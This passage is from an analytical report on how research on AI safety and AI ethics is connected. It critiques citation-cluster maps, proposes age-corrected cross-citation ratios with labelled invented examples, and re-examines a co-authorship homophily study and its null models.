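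Even so, the new map has a large cluster for part of the recent work. ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* reports that cluster 28702, "Security and Safety of Language Models", has a growth rating of 99.97, which puts it among the 50 fastest-growing clusters in all of science. A language model wrote every cluster's title from the cluster's keywords, fields and ten core papers, so it is worth checking the papers before assuming that this cluster includes alignment research as well as work on attacks.

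Outsiders can now find safety research in the map more easily, because ETO published the cluster data in July 2026, including titles, keywords and the OpenAlex identifiers of each cluster's top papers. ETO's safety labels are also available for OpenAlex, so a researcher could check how many of a cluster's top papers carry the label instead of relying on the cluster's title. Growth is still hard to study, since ETO adds new articles to fixed clusters and does not record how clusters split or merge from one version to the next.

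### How a co-citation map would differ

All these versions of the map link a paper to the works in its own reference list. A co-citation map links two works when later papers cite both, so a work's position depends on how later papers cite it. The four-cluster map in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of AI safety instead links words that occur in the same title or abstract.

*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) uses co-citation to map a neighbouring subject. It groups the works that studies of trust in AI cite together, and finds three main clusters. Eight of the ten most influential works are in one cluster. Three reviews and models of trust, published between 1995 and 2015, have the most co-citations and connect the clusters. A cluster of more recent work includes a 2016 paper by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues on explaining a classifier's predictions, Tim Miller's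 2019 article on social science research about explanation, and a 2018 study by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues on people's reluctance to use imperfect algorithms.

Ribeiro's paper is also the one cited most by papers in Toney and Probasco's 18 clusters. On CSET's map it belongs to a cluster of technical work on interpretable models. On the trust map it appears near work by psychologists, because people who study trust cite it alongside psychology. Part of this contrast arises because the two maps cover different papers, but we should expect this sort of difference.

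In the invented corpus, direct citation connects A, B, C, D and F in one group, and the only link between safety and ethics runs from D to C. Co-citation includes only A, B and C, because nobody has cited D, E or F. The link from D to C disappears, but B and C, a safety paper and an ethics paper that don't cite each other, are directly linked because F cites both. A co-citation map of AI safety would therefore leave out much of the newest work but show more clearly which older works people regard as belonging together.

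A co-citation map would also give great weight to surveys. A survey with 100 references adds 100 links to a direct-citation map, but it creates 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 co-cited pairs. If half of its references are to safety papers and half to ethics papers, 2,500 of those pairs join the two literatures. A few broad surveys of "responsible AI" could therefore make safety and ethics look closely connected even if almost no other papers cited both. Analysts can limit this effect by giving less weight to each pair from a long reference list.

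Co-citation could help explain why *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is grouped with *The Singularity Is Near*. If papers that cite *Concrete Problems* usually cite the adversarial-examples literature as well, the grouping is due in large part to the rule that each paper belongs to only one cluster. If they usually cite *Superintelligence* and little technical work, the separation hinted at in Toner and Acharya's appendix was real.

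## Measuring how often the three literatures cite one another

Counting the citations between safety, ethics and mainstream machine learning papers is the most direct way to find out whether researchers in the three fields use one another's work.

No study found for this report counts how often all three literatures cite one another. Claims that they rarely do so therefore rest on partial counts or on co-authorship data.

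### The nine counts and a baseline

The citation counts form a table with a row for each citing literature and a column for each cited one. The figures below are invented and describe a corpus of 50,000 papers, of which 500 are on safety (1%), 1,000 on ethics (2%) and 48,500 on mainstream machine learning (97%). They exclude references to works outside the corpus.

| Citing literature | Citations to safety | Citations to ethics | Citations to mainstream | Total |
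|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2,000 | 300 | 7,700 | 10,000 |
| Ethics | 100 | 7,000 | 12,900 | 20,000 |
| Mainstream | 5,000 | 10,000 | 985,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 3% of safety's citations go to ethics, which sounds like neglect. But ethics papers are only 2% of the corpus. If safety researchers picked their references at random, they would cite ethics

10,000 × 1,000 / 50,000 = 200 times.

They cited it 300 times, or 1.5 times as often as chance predicts. Dividing every cell by its expected value in the same way gives these ratios:

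| Citing literature | Safety | Ethics | Mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 20.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Ethics | 0.5 | 17.5 | 0.7 |
| Mainstream | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The table need not be symmetrical, because one community can cite another without being cited back. Here, safety researchers cite ethics work more often than expected by chance, while ethics researchers cite safety work half as often as expected by chance. A single rate for the pair would not show this difference.

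A ratio below 1 is normal between two subjects, because people in any specialism cite their own subject far more than chance predicts, which leaves fewer references for everything else. The ratio of 0.5 is therefore not evidence that ethics researchers are hostile to safety, and mainstream researchers in the example cite safety at the same rate. To tell whether 0.5 is unusually low, a researcher would need the ratios for other pairs, such as ethics and computer vision.

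Another possible baseline uses the citations a literature receives instead of the number of papers in it. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, used a baseline of this kind to divide a citation network into communities. In a network with *m* citations, the expected number from paper *j* to paper *i* is

(references made by *j* × citations received by *i*) / *m*.

The same formula works for whole literatures. Ethics receives 17,300 of the 1,030,000 citations in the invented corpus, so the expected number of citations from safety to ethics falls from 200 to 168 and the ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.8. This ratio shows whether safety researchers cite ethics more than researchers in general do. It can fail to detect neglect, because if everyone ignored ethics equally, the expected number would be tiny and the ratio would still be close to 1.

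### Allowing for age

A paper from 2021 can't cite one from 2024. Safety's recent growth makes this a serious problem, since most of its papers did not exist when much of the ethics literature was written. A researcher can correct for it by working out the expected number separately for each year of publication *y* and adding up the results:

E = Σ R(y) × N(y) / T(y).

R(y) is the number of references that the citing literature makes to papers from year *y*. N(y) is the number of papers from that year in the cited literature, and T(y) is the number in the whole corpus.

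The example below applies the formula to ethics papers that cite 1,000 conference papers. The references are invented, but the shares for safety are those Silva and Oduro found at ten conferences.

| Year of the cited paper | References (invented) | Safety's share of papers | Expected citations to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 400 | 0.5% | 2.0 |
| 2021 and 2022 | 300 | 0.7% | 2.2 |
| 2023 | 200 | 1.5% | 3.0 |
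| 2024 | 100 | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| All | 1,000 | | 11.2 |

Safety made up 3.1% of papers from 2020 to 2025, so an uncorrected calculation would give 31 expected citations. If the ethics papers cited safety 16 times, that would be about half the uncorrected number but 1.4 times the corrected one. The correction would therefore change the conclusion from fewer citations than expected to more.

The correction makes much less difference to citations from safety to ethics. Ethics kept a fairly steady share of papers, so the expected number of citations to ethics among the same 1,000 references falls only from 61 to about 57. Without the correction, ethics researchers would seem to neglect safety more than safety researchers neglect ethics, merely because safety is the younger literature.

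### The counts that exist

A later version of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study, covering 3,555 papers, comes closest to a direct measure of how often safety and ethics papers cite each other's field. They used GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, to check whether each paper refers to the other field at all, using the full text where they could get it. About 40% of the safety papers referred to ethics, and about 25% of the ethics papers referred to safety.

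These are shares of papers, and the corresponding shares of citations could be very small. Suppose every safety paper has 50 references, each with an independent 1% chance of going to ethics. The share of papers with at least one such reference is then

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40%.

A chance of about 0.6% per reference would produce the 25% for ethics papers. So four in ten safety papers could cite ethics work even if 99% of the safety literature's citations go elsewhere.

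The gap between 40% and 25% does not show that safety researchers are more open-minded, because the sizes of the two literatures could also produce it. Silva and Oduro counted 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers among 69,290. If every paper took ten references at random from that collection, 47% of safety papers would cite ethics at least once, and 27% of ethics papers would cite safety. With 50 random references per paper, the figures would be 96% and 80%. Nobody has published the number of relevant references per paper, so it is impossible to say whether the observed 40% and 25% are above or below chance.

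The label is also broad, since a paper that names the other field without citing anything from it can count as referring to it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report how well their own judgments agreed with the model's scores for depth of engagement, but those figures don't cover this simpler label. Their study leaves out mainstream machine learning, so it bears on only two of the six kinds of cross-citation.

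Laufer and colleagues downloaded 224 papers and abstracts from the 2018 to 2021 editions of the FAccT conference. They built a network from the FAccT papers, the works those papers cite and the works that cite them. The network covers only the first three editions because their main source of citation data dates from 2020. They then searched the network for citation clusters, which they call communities.

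One of the largest communities combines fairness and machine learning. Others in the top ten cover explainability, bias in computer vision, bias in word embeddings, recommender systems, and privacy and security. FAccT's citation links therefore reach well into technical subjects. But the network includes a machine learning paper only if it cites a FAccT paper or a FAccT paper cites it. It leaves out all the machine learning papers with no such link, which a cross-citation rate would have to include. Laufer and colleagues use line thickness on a diagram to show the volume of citations between communities, but they don't compare that volume with an expected number for each pair of fields.

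None of the ten communities is about AI safety. This is weak evidence of separation, because there was so little safety research to cite. Silva and Oduro found only 34 safety papers at their ten conferences in 2020. Laufer and colleagues also surveyed people affiliated with FAccT, but only 60 of the 918 people they contacted replied. Safety was among the values that respondents wanted the conference to address in future. Respondents rated the conference's success in exposing members to other disciplines at 3.95 out of 5, but the question did not single out AI safety.

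In the newest count, *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) collected 692 papers on bias, almost all published since 2015. They compared the papers' total citations in OpenAlex with the citations that came from other papers in the collection.

| Subject | Papers | All citations per citation from the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 115 | 76.7 |
| Language models and language processing | 151 | 50.1 |
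| Methods based on graphs | 38 | 35.8 |
| General fairness | 319 | 28.1 |
| Recommender systems | 69 | 23.1 |

For general fairness, the ratio of 28.1 to 1 means that less than 4% of citations came from the 692 papers in the collection. The rest could include many citations from other fairness papers, because the collection is small. Silva and Oduro found 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination at ten conferences in six years, more than twice as many as the whole collection. A citation from a fairness paper that Shrestha and colleagues did not collect counts as an outside citation, just like one from a cardiologist or a safety researcher. Adding more papers to the collection would therefore lower the ratios even if nobody's citing habits changed.

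Shrestha and colleagues think the high ratio for health reflects broad reach across disciplines, and the lower one for general fairness reflects heavy reliance on the field's own foundational work. Both readings are plausible, since medicine has an enormous literature. But their collection method also matters, because they found some papers by following citation links from others, which makes a collection more densely connected than one drawn from a list of conference proceedings. They also don't divide the outside citations by field, so their data can't fill any cell of the three-way table.

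### Citations or co-authorship as evidence

Roytburg and Miller argue that citations are noisy, their meaning is uncertain, and their direction makes them awkward to analyse. They argue that co-authorship shows collaboration most directly and involves full engagement with another person's research. They add that AI papers have many authors, which makes the co-authorship network dense.

Citations are noisy, so a single one is weak evidence. Noise matters less in a count of thousands, because careless citations affect every cell of the table and random ones tend to average out. It can still distort the comparison if it affects one cell more than the others, as would a habit of naming a well-known fairness paper in the last sentence of an introduction. A researcher can check for this by reading a sample of the citations.

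The direction of citations shows which literature draws on another. Co-authorship can't show this because it has no direction. Laufer and colleagues also used direction to improve how they grouped papers into communities. A little-known paper often cites a famous one on a different subject, but a famous paper that cites a little-known one is more likely to share its subject.

The strongest of the three objections is that a citation's meaning is unclear, since it may reflect anything from years of study to a glance at an abstract. But co-authorship has a similar problem, because a long author list can include people who barely spoke to one another.

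Co-authorship doesn't show when researchers read and use the work of people they have never written with. Thousands of researchers have built on *Attention Is All You Need*, and hardly any of them have written a paper with one of its eight authors. A study based on co-authorship would find almost no connection between the two groups. Writing a paper together also takes far more time than reading one, so even two fields that follow each other closely should look further apart by co-authorship than by citation.

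Roytburg and Miller acknowledge this in their limitations, but when they discuss the same network, they call the intellectual exchange between safety and ethics tenuous and dependent on a few people. Their data support that description of collaboration, but they would need citations or other evidence of reading to support it for intellectual exchange.

### Likely errors in a citation count

Missing references are probably the worst problem. Laufer and colleagues found incomplete citation data in both of the databases they used, so they repeated their analysis in each as a check. References missing at random would hardly change the ratios, but databases are especially likely to miss references to and from forum posts, which are mostly part of the safety literature. If the safety papers in the invented corpus had another 2,000 references to safety posts, the share of their references going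 to ethics would drop from 3% to 2.5%.

Citation counts miss research that was never published. Juric and colleagues suggested that some work on reward hacking and on whether people can interrupt a system might be missing because researchers decided not to publish it. Preprints also complicate the measurement. If a database lists a preprint and its conference version separately, it splits the citations between them, and if it uses the later date, some papers seem to cite work that came out after they did.

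Hostile papers account for little of the citation between AI ethics and AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 5.5% of the ethics papers that refer to safety try to discredit it, which they call radical confrontation. Among safety papers that refer to ethics, the figure is 0.9%. Removing the confrontational papers would lower the share of ethics papers that refer to safety from 25% to roughly 24%. These figures don't include brief dismissive remarks in papers about something else, so the true amount of hostility is higher.

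About 90% of the ethics papers that refer to safety, and about 94% of the safety papers that refer to ethics, don't engage in any depth with the other field's positions. A cross-citation rate should therefore come with an estimate of how many citations contribute to the citing paper's argument.

A few famous papers could also account for much of a cross-citation rate. In Shrestha and colleagues' collection, papers have a mean of 93.5 citations but a median of 9. The three most-cited papers, by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (5,913 citations), Emily Bender and colleagues (5,297) and Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (3,331), together received more than a fifth of all citations to the collection. If 100 of the 300 citations from safety to ethics in the invented table went to one paper, the ratio without that paper would be 1.0 instead of 1.5. That would suggest that safety researchers know one work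 of ethics well and otherwise cite the field no more often than expected by chance.

New papers need time to collect citations, but their reference lists are complete when they appear. A study done now can therefore measure what 2025 papers cite, but it is too early to judge who will cite them. Comparing the references of papers from 2021, 2023 and 2025 would show whether the literatures are moving together or apart, provided the expected numbers are corrected for age.

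### What a sound study would need

Most of the data exist. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their annotated list of safety and ethics papers with their code, and OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar supply references for a large part of the literature. The work would go roughly as follows:

1. Choose the papers without following citation links, from complete conference proceedings and a dated list of preprints. Include mainstream machine learning, and label everything under both a narrow and a broad definition of safety.
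2. Collect the references from two databases and merge the versions of each paper under its earliest date. Check a few hundred reference lists by hand, and report the share of references found for each literature. Count forum posts separately, so that readers can see the result with and without them.
3. Fill in the nine cells for each pair of citing and cited years. Leave out authors' citations to their own papers, because someone who works in both fields would otherwise create cross-citations alone.
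4. Calculate the expected numbers with the age correction. Then shuffle the labels "safety", "ethics" and "mainstream" among papers of the same year about 1,000 times, and recalculate the ratios after each shuffle. The spread of the results shows how far a ratio can stray from 1 by luck.
5. Calculate the same ratios for other pairs of subjects of similar size, such as ethics and recommender systems, to find out how much separation is normal.
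6. Repeat the calculation without the ten most-cited papers in each literature.
7. Have two people read about 400 randomly chosen cross-citations in each direction between safety and ethics, and sort them into passing mentions, criticism and real use. With 400, the margin of error for any of these shares is at most 5 percentage points.

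## Measuring who writes papers with whom

Nobody has published full counts of citations between AI safety and AI ethics, but Roytburg and Miller have measured how often researchers in the two fields write papers together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations are within one field, and that the connections between the fields depend on a small number of people. The first result holds up fairly well when recalculated, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

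### The network and its labels

Roytburg and Miller built the network from the 6,442 papers that passed their keyword and language-model filters. These papers have 20,690 authors, of whom 16,126 wrote only one of them. Roytburg and Miller dropped these single-paper authors because they feared that the network would otherwise be too sparse to analyse, and that homophily, the share of links joining members of the same group, would depend on how many such authors each field had. The remaining 4,564 authors are the nodes, and a link joins any two who wrote a paper together.

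Authors count as pure safety, pure ethics or mixed by the same rule as papers, applied to the keyword matches in all their papers.

| Authors | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With one paper (dropped) | 8,401 (52%) | 6,261 (39%) | 1,464 (9%) |
| With two or more (in the network) | 1,233 (27%) | 1,003 (22%) | 2,328 (51%) |

More than half of the people in the network have therefore matched both keyword lists at some point. That sounds like a lot of crossing over, but a second paper gives everyone a second chance to match the other list. If authors drew two papers at random from the corpus, the share of mixed authors would be

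1 − 0.446² − 0.459² ≈ 59%,

and it would be higher still for authors with three papers or more. The actual 51% suggests that people tend to stay in their own field, though not very strictly. Some of the mixing is also a matter of vocabulary, because "interpretability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" an ethics one.

Roytburg and Miller also built a second network, in which the nodes are papers and a link joins two papers that share an author.

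| Network | Homophily overall | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 83.1% | 73.5% | 68.2% |
| Papers | 71.2% | 46.5% | 61.6% |

### Taking the 83.1% apart

It may look odd that the overall figure is higher than the figures for both groups. The reason is that a link between a safety author and an ethics author counts against both groups but only once in the total. Let S, E and X be the shares of links within safety, within ethics and between the two. Then

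S / (S + X) = 0.735, E / (E + X) = 0.682 and S + E + X = 1.

The solution is S = 46.9%, E = 36.2% and X = 16.9%. S and E add up to 83.1%, as reported.

To judge that figure, we need to know what random mixing would give. Every link has two ends. Safety authors hold S + X/2 = 55.3% of the ends and ethics authors hold 44.7%. If the ends paired up at random, the share of links within a group would be

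0.553² + 0.447² ≈ 51%.

The other 49% would cross between the groups. The real network has 16.9%, about a third as many. The same correction for chance as in Cohen's kappa puts this on a scale from 0 (random mixing) to 1 (complete separation):

(0.831 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) ≈ 0.66.

Comparisons with other fields are misleading without such a correction. The blogger bradleclerc's *Closing the Gap* compares the 83.1% with a study of Brazilian science in which 64.8% of collaborations stayed within a discipline, but warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The warning is right, because the share expected by chance depends on the number of groups. With only two groups, half of the links would fall within a group by chance. With ten disciplines of equal size, a tenth would, and 64.8% would then score 0.61 on the same scale, nearly as high as safety and ethics.

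### What happened to the mixed authors

The equations above use only two groups and reproduce the published overall figure for each full network. They also match, to within rounding, the figures for the four versions of each network that Roytburg and Miller made by removing the best-connected nodes. The calculation therefore can't have treated mixed authors as a third group, and the paper does not explain how it handled them.

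The network must have included mixed authors. Under the stated rule, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never share a link, because a paper they wrote together would have to match only safety keywords and only ethics keywords at once. Without mixed authors, the network would have had no cross-links and a homophily of 100%. Roytburg and Miller most likely assigned each mixed author to the side with more of that author's keyword matches. They have released their code and filtered data, so somebody could check this.

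If that is what they did, they describe the result incorrectly. They write that over four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". But mixed authors make up 51% of the network, and unless mixed authors have fewer co-authors than everyone else, they take part in at least half of all links. At most half of the links could then be between two authors who have each published in only one of the fields.

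The side a mixed author is assigned to can also decide whether a link counts as within one field or between the two. In the invented corpus near the start of this report, only Costa and Diallo have two papers each, so they would be the only authors in the network. Diallo has written two ethics papers, and Costa has written one on each subject. Their link gives a homophily of 100% if Costa counts as an ethics author and 0% if Costa counts as a safety author. Across thousands of links, such choices should partly cancel out, but with half of the authors mixed, the 83.1% could shift noticeably under another rule. Publishing a three-way table, with mixed authors as a separate group, would remove this uncertainty.

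The network of papers largely avoids this problem, because a researcher with one safety paper and one ethics paper links the two groups and doesn't have to be assigned to either. Only the 9.5% of papers that are themselves mixed still need to be classified. In this network, 28.8% of links cross between the groups, about 60% of the 48% expected under random mixing. The groups are therefore separated, but much less strongly than in the network of authors.

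Roytburg and Miller attribute the difference to a small number of bridge authors who connect the literature. This explanation has some merit, because an author with 20 papers creates 190 links between papers, while an author with two creates one. But 2,328 people in the author network have matched both keyword lists, so the connections may not depend on just a few authors.

### Two ways of simulating chance

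The study tests its results against two null models, each run 1,000 times. *Label shuffling* keeps every link in place and reassigns the authors' labels at random. *Degree-preserving rewiring* keeps the labels and each author's number of links, called the author's degree, but changes who is linked to whom. It replaces two links, say Ann–Ben and Carla–Dev, with Ann–Dev and Carla–Ben, and repeats such swaps until the original pattern is gone. Homophily in the real network is higher than in both kinds of random network, with p-values far below 0.01.

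Unfortunately, both tests are too easy to pass, because an author's label and an author's links come from the same papers. Suppose that nobody has any preference between the fields. Half of all papers are on safety and half on ethics, each author has written two on subjects picked at random, and a coin decides the label of anyone with one of each. Take two people who wrote a safety paper together. Each of them has a 3/4 chance of the label "safety", because that paper already counts towards it. The chance that their labels agree is

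(3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5%.

Shuffling the authors' labels would give a baseline of 50% and show homophily even if there were none. The true baseline must be higher than 62.5%, because two people who wrote both of their papers together always have the same score. How much higher depends on how many such pairs there are, which only the raw data can show. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate each author's label. I expect 83.1% would still exceed the baseline from that test, since half of the authors with two or more papers have never matched the other field's keywords, but by less than the gap between 83% and 51%.

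Another weakness of rewiring is that it breaks up the tightly linked groups that joint papers produce in every subject. A paper with ten authors creates 45 links among ten people, and rewiring scatters those links across the whole network. The random networks therefore have shorter routes between people and fewer bottlenecks than the real one.

The choice of control can change a finding. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities in the Computer Science coauthorship network* (2025) measured homophily by race and gender with a permutation test that controls for each person's number of coauthorship links. It found strong racial homophily among White, East Asian and Indian authors but did not reproduce earlier findings that men tend to write with men. The earlier studies may not have properly controlled for the structure of the network, or computer scientists may differ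 from other researchers in this respect.

### Bridge authors

The claim that a few people connect the fields is based on the shortest paths between their authors. For each pair of a safety author and an ethics author, Roytburg and Miller find the shortest chain of co-authors between them. They calculate what share of these chains run through the best-connected 1% of authors (about 46 people) or the best-connected 5% (about 228). They then remove the authors with the highest degree and calculate the shares again.

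| Authors removed | Top 1%: real | Shuffled | Rewired | Top 5%: real | Shuffled | Rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The top 1% carry 58.0% of the paths between safety and ethics. With shuffled labels they still carry 52.9%. In other words, if we split these authors into two groups at random, the same 46 people would carry more than half of the paths between those groups too. Well-connected researchers are on most routes between anybody and anybody. Only about five percentage points of the 58.0% have anything to do with safety and ethics, and for the top 5% the difference is less than two points. (The abstract attributes this last result to 5% of papers, but the results section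 gives it for authors.)

The column shows the share of paths that run through a particular set of people. It falls to zero once the top 1% of bridge authors are gone because no path can run through people who have left the network, however many other paths remain. It is also zero in both kinds of random network. The fall to zero therefore doesn't show that the two communities end up "completely disconnected", as bradleclerc takes it to mean.

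The study's own results also show that some connections between the fields remain. After 100 authors are removed, homophily in the author network is 85.8%, so 14.2% of the remaining links cross between the fields. After 400 are removed, 9.3% do.

The second row is slightly puzzling because removing 50 authors should remove all 46 in the top 1%. Perhaps the top 1% were chosen by a measure of centrality other than degree, in which case a few of them would remain after the first 50 removals.

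The table gives little support for Roytburg and Miller's claim that connectivity falls much faster than in their null models. Between the first row and the last, the top 5%'s share drops by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. Over the first 50 removals, the top 1%'s share falls a little faster than with shuffled labels, but the remaining 13.2% is not significantly different from the shuffled 14.1%. To show that the bridges are fragile, one would have to count how many safety–ethics pairs still have any path between them after the removals, and compare that with the same count for pairs inside each field.

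The rise in homophily is better evidence that prolific people matter. Removing 200 authors, about 4% of the network, cuts the share of links that cross between the fields from 16.9% to 10.3%, so the best-connected researchers hold a disproportionate share of those links. The effect is gradual, though, as the first 100 removals raise homophily by only 2.7 points. The preprint's abstract included the claim that removing even a small number of authors or papers "dramatically increases network segregation", but the published abstract omits it.

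In the corresponding test on the network of papers, Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected papers, and safety's homophily rose from 46.5% to 62.0%. They conclude that a few hub papers had supplied most of safety's contact with ethics. But most of the links that disappeared belonged to ethics papers, and safety's share of the link ends rose from 39% to 54%. Under random mixing, a group with a share *p* of the link ends has a homophily of *p* / (2 − *p*), so safety's expected homophily rises from 25% to 37%. This change in the groups' relative sizes could account for twelve of the fifteen points.

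### How far apart the authors are

The last measure is the share of pairs that a chain of co-authors can connect within a given number of steps. The full figures appear only in Roytburg and Miller's preprint.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At three steps, mixed pairs are the least connected, as one would expect if the fields were separate. At five and seven steps, they are better connected than pairs of ethics researchers. Mixed pairs fall below the average of the two groups by 2.4 points at five steps and 1.0 at seven, but the difference at seven is not statistically significant. Ethics researchers seem to be hard to reach from anywhere, including from other parts of ethics.

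Roytburg and Miller emphasise a different comparison, between the 16.9% at five steps and the 21.5% they would expect with random labels. The 21.5% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the row. Shuffling labels among the same authors doesn't alter how many pairs are connected overall, so the chance figure should equal the average over all pairs. If 55% of the authors are in safety, as among the pure authors, that average is

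0.55² × 23.6% + 0.45² × 15.0% + 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 × 16.9% ≈ 18.5%.

For the average to reach 21.5%, safety would need 83% of the authors. One explanation is that the rows cover only pure authors, while the shuffle also gave labels to mixed authors. Mixed authors have probably written more papers and are easier to reach, so including them would raise the chance figure. In that case, much of the gap between 16.9% and 21.5% reflects how well connected mixed authors are, and the part we can attribute to separation would be closer to 1.6 points than 4.6.

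The study also compares path lengths, treating two people as closer the more papers they have written together. The averages are similar, but the distribution for mixed pairs is shifted towards longer distances. The comparison leaves out pairs with no path between them.

Together, the results support the claim that people who write about safety mostly coauthor with others who do, and likewise in ethics. The results don't establish that the links between the fields are unusually fragile, or that a typical safety researcher is far from a typical ethics researcher by the standards of this network.

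### What Roytburg and Miller say about their limits, and what they propose

Roytburg and Miller acknowledge the limits of co-authorship data and of a corpus drawn only from conferences. They also acknowledge that dividing safety from ethics differently could change the numbers, and that requiring two papers per author makes the results less representative of newcomers. Leaving out newcomers could make the fields look more or less separate than they are. For example, the network excludes a student who writes a single paper with supervisors from both fields, even though that student would link the two.

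They end with three proposals. The first is shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model to both resist jailbreaks and meet a group fairness standard. The second is to combine methods, such as using interpretability tools in bias audits, or using participatory design from ethics to decide which human values a supervised system should follow. The third is joint conference tracks, workshops and doctoral meetings that require technical and social scientists to write together, with review panels drawn from both groups. They observe that even IASEAI, the conference that published their paper, tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

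These may be good ideas, but the network can't show that they would work, because it has no information about whether mixed teams do better research. Joint venues would also spoil the measure, because a conference that accepts only papers by mixed teams would increase the number of cross-links whether or not anybody's thinking changed.

### Who connects the institutions within safety

*What holds AI safety together?*, a 2026 forum post by a group of social science PhD students, looks at collaboration inside AI safety. The students hand-picked 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, which have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. They wanted the papers that practitioners regard as the canon, so they started from landmark papers, followed prominent researchers on social media, forums and Google Scholar, and checked the result against four reading lists.

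More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected component, in which a chain of co-authors joins any two people. Academic and company authors form distinct clusters within it. When the students linked institutions instead of people, elite universities had the highest eigenvector centrality, a measure that gives more weight to links with well-connected institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were the three institutions with the most papers but ranked much lower on this measure. The students conclude that the frontier laboratories are surprisingly insular.

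They also report an assortativity of 0.087, presumably for types of institution. On this scale, 0 means that universities, companies and nonprofits collaborate without regard to type, and 1 means that each collaborates only with its own type. The low value fits their picture of safety as a "trading zone" between sectors. However, a paper written entirely inside one laboratory creates no link between institutions, so it can't affect the coefficient, and neither can a laboratory that never works with outsiders.

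Most of the people who connect the sectors have had more than one affiliation. Such people make up less than 10% of authors but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness centrality, which measures how many of the shortest paths between other authors run through a person. Many of them moved between universities and industry in mid-career. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), a sociology conference abstract that appears to continue the project, similarly describes people with "hybrid credentials" as joining the academic and commercial worlds.

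The percentages are compatible only if most authors have a betweenness of zero, so that far fewer than a quarter are above the cut-off. Ten percent of 1,815 authors is 181 people, and if they are 60% of a group, the group has at most about 300 members, but a quarter of 1,815 is 454. It is quite likely that most authors score zero, because an author with one paper always does. All of that author's co-authors already have direct links to one another, so no shortest path passes through the author.

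Part of this result would appear even if changing jobs made no difference. A person needs at least two papers to list different affiliations on different papers, and also to have a betweenness above zero, so people with several affiliations would be overrepresented among the connectors. The fair comparison is with authors who have as many papers but have kept the same affiliation.

Large teams also have a strong influence. The students reduce the weight of each link to 1/√(*n* − 1) for a paper with *n* authors. A ten-author paper has 45 links, so it contributes a total weight of 45 × 1/3 = 15, while a two-author paper contributes 1. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead would lower the ten-author paper's total to 5 and make each paper's total weight proportional to its number of authors.

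Commenters on the post mostly criticised the sample. One pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, lists about 185 papers of its own, and estimated that adding the output of such programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. Fellows often give their university as their affiliation, so universities may look more central than they are. The students agreed that this could be a problem and said they planned to compare their results with a larger corpus. They had avoided keywords because they feared distorting the results in such a fragmented field, which was reasonable given how keywords performed in other studies.

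A canon is a poor sample for measuring connection because famous papers tend to have famous authors, who have many collaborators. The 95% in one component therefore probably overstates how connected safety researchers are in general. In Roytburg and Miller's much wider network, only 40% of pairs of safety authors are within seven steps of each other.

Nor does the post show whether the laboratories' insularity is peculiar to safety. The students say they want a comparison with another field, and Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) supply something close to one for AI preprints from 2021 to 2025. They count papers with both academic and industry authors, and divide by the number expected if teams of the same sizes drew their members at random. When every author is one or the other, the expected share for a team of *k* people is

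P(*k*) = 1 − *a*ᵏ − *b*ᵏ,

where *a* and *b* are the academic and industry shares of all authors. Among the papers they could classify, 28% were mixed. If every paper had five authors, *a* would be about 0.78 and random teams would be mixed 72% of the time, roughly two and a half times as often. Maganur and Kejriwal use the real team sizes and also find far less collaboration than expected, in every subfield they examined.

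Across AI research, then, companies and universities write fewer papers together than random mixing would produce, and safety may be no different. Random mixing is a strict standard, though, because people mostly write with colleagues at their own institution, so any two universities would also fall short of it. A model of this kind would suit the safety–ethics question better than rewiring does, because it keeps each paper's team together.

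### Links with mainstream machine learning

Neither co-authorship study has a group for mainstream machine learning, so the claims that mainstream researchers rarely write with people in safety or ethics remain untested. Roytburg and Miller removed general machine learning papers before they built their network. If a safety researcher and an ethics researcher have each written about image recognition with the same colleague, the network omits those papers and the two may look unconnected. The comparison with Silva and Oduro's labels suggested that some mainstream papers were probably mislabeled as safety and kept, so some of the collaboration counted as within safety may be with mainstream researchers.

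The available evidence on this point is anecdotal. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, ignore mainstream venues and rediscover known methods. It also lists reasons safety researchers outside universities gave the AI professor David Krueger for not publishing at machine learning conferences, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." These accounts are about the part of the field that avoids conferences, whereas Roytburg and Miller's safety authors all published at one. A network that kept the general machine learning papers and added preprints could show whether the two groups of safety researchers differ in how often they write with people outside the field.

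## Comparing what the papers say and whether they are converging

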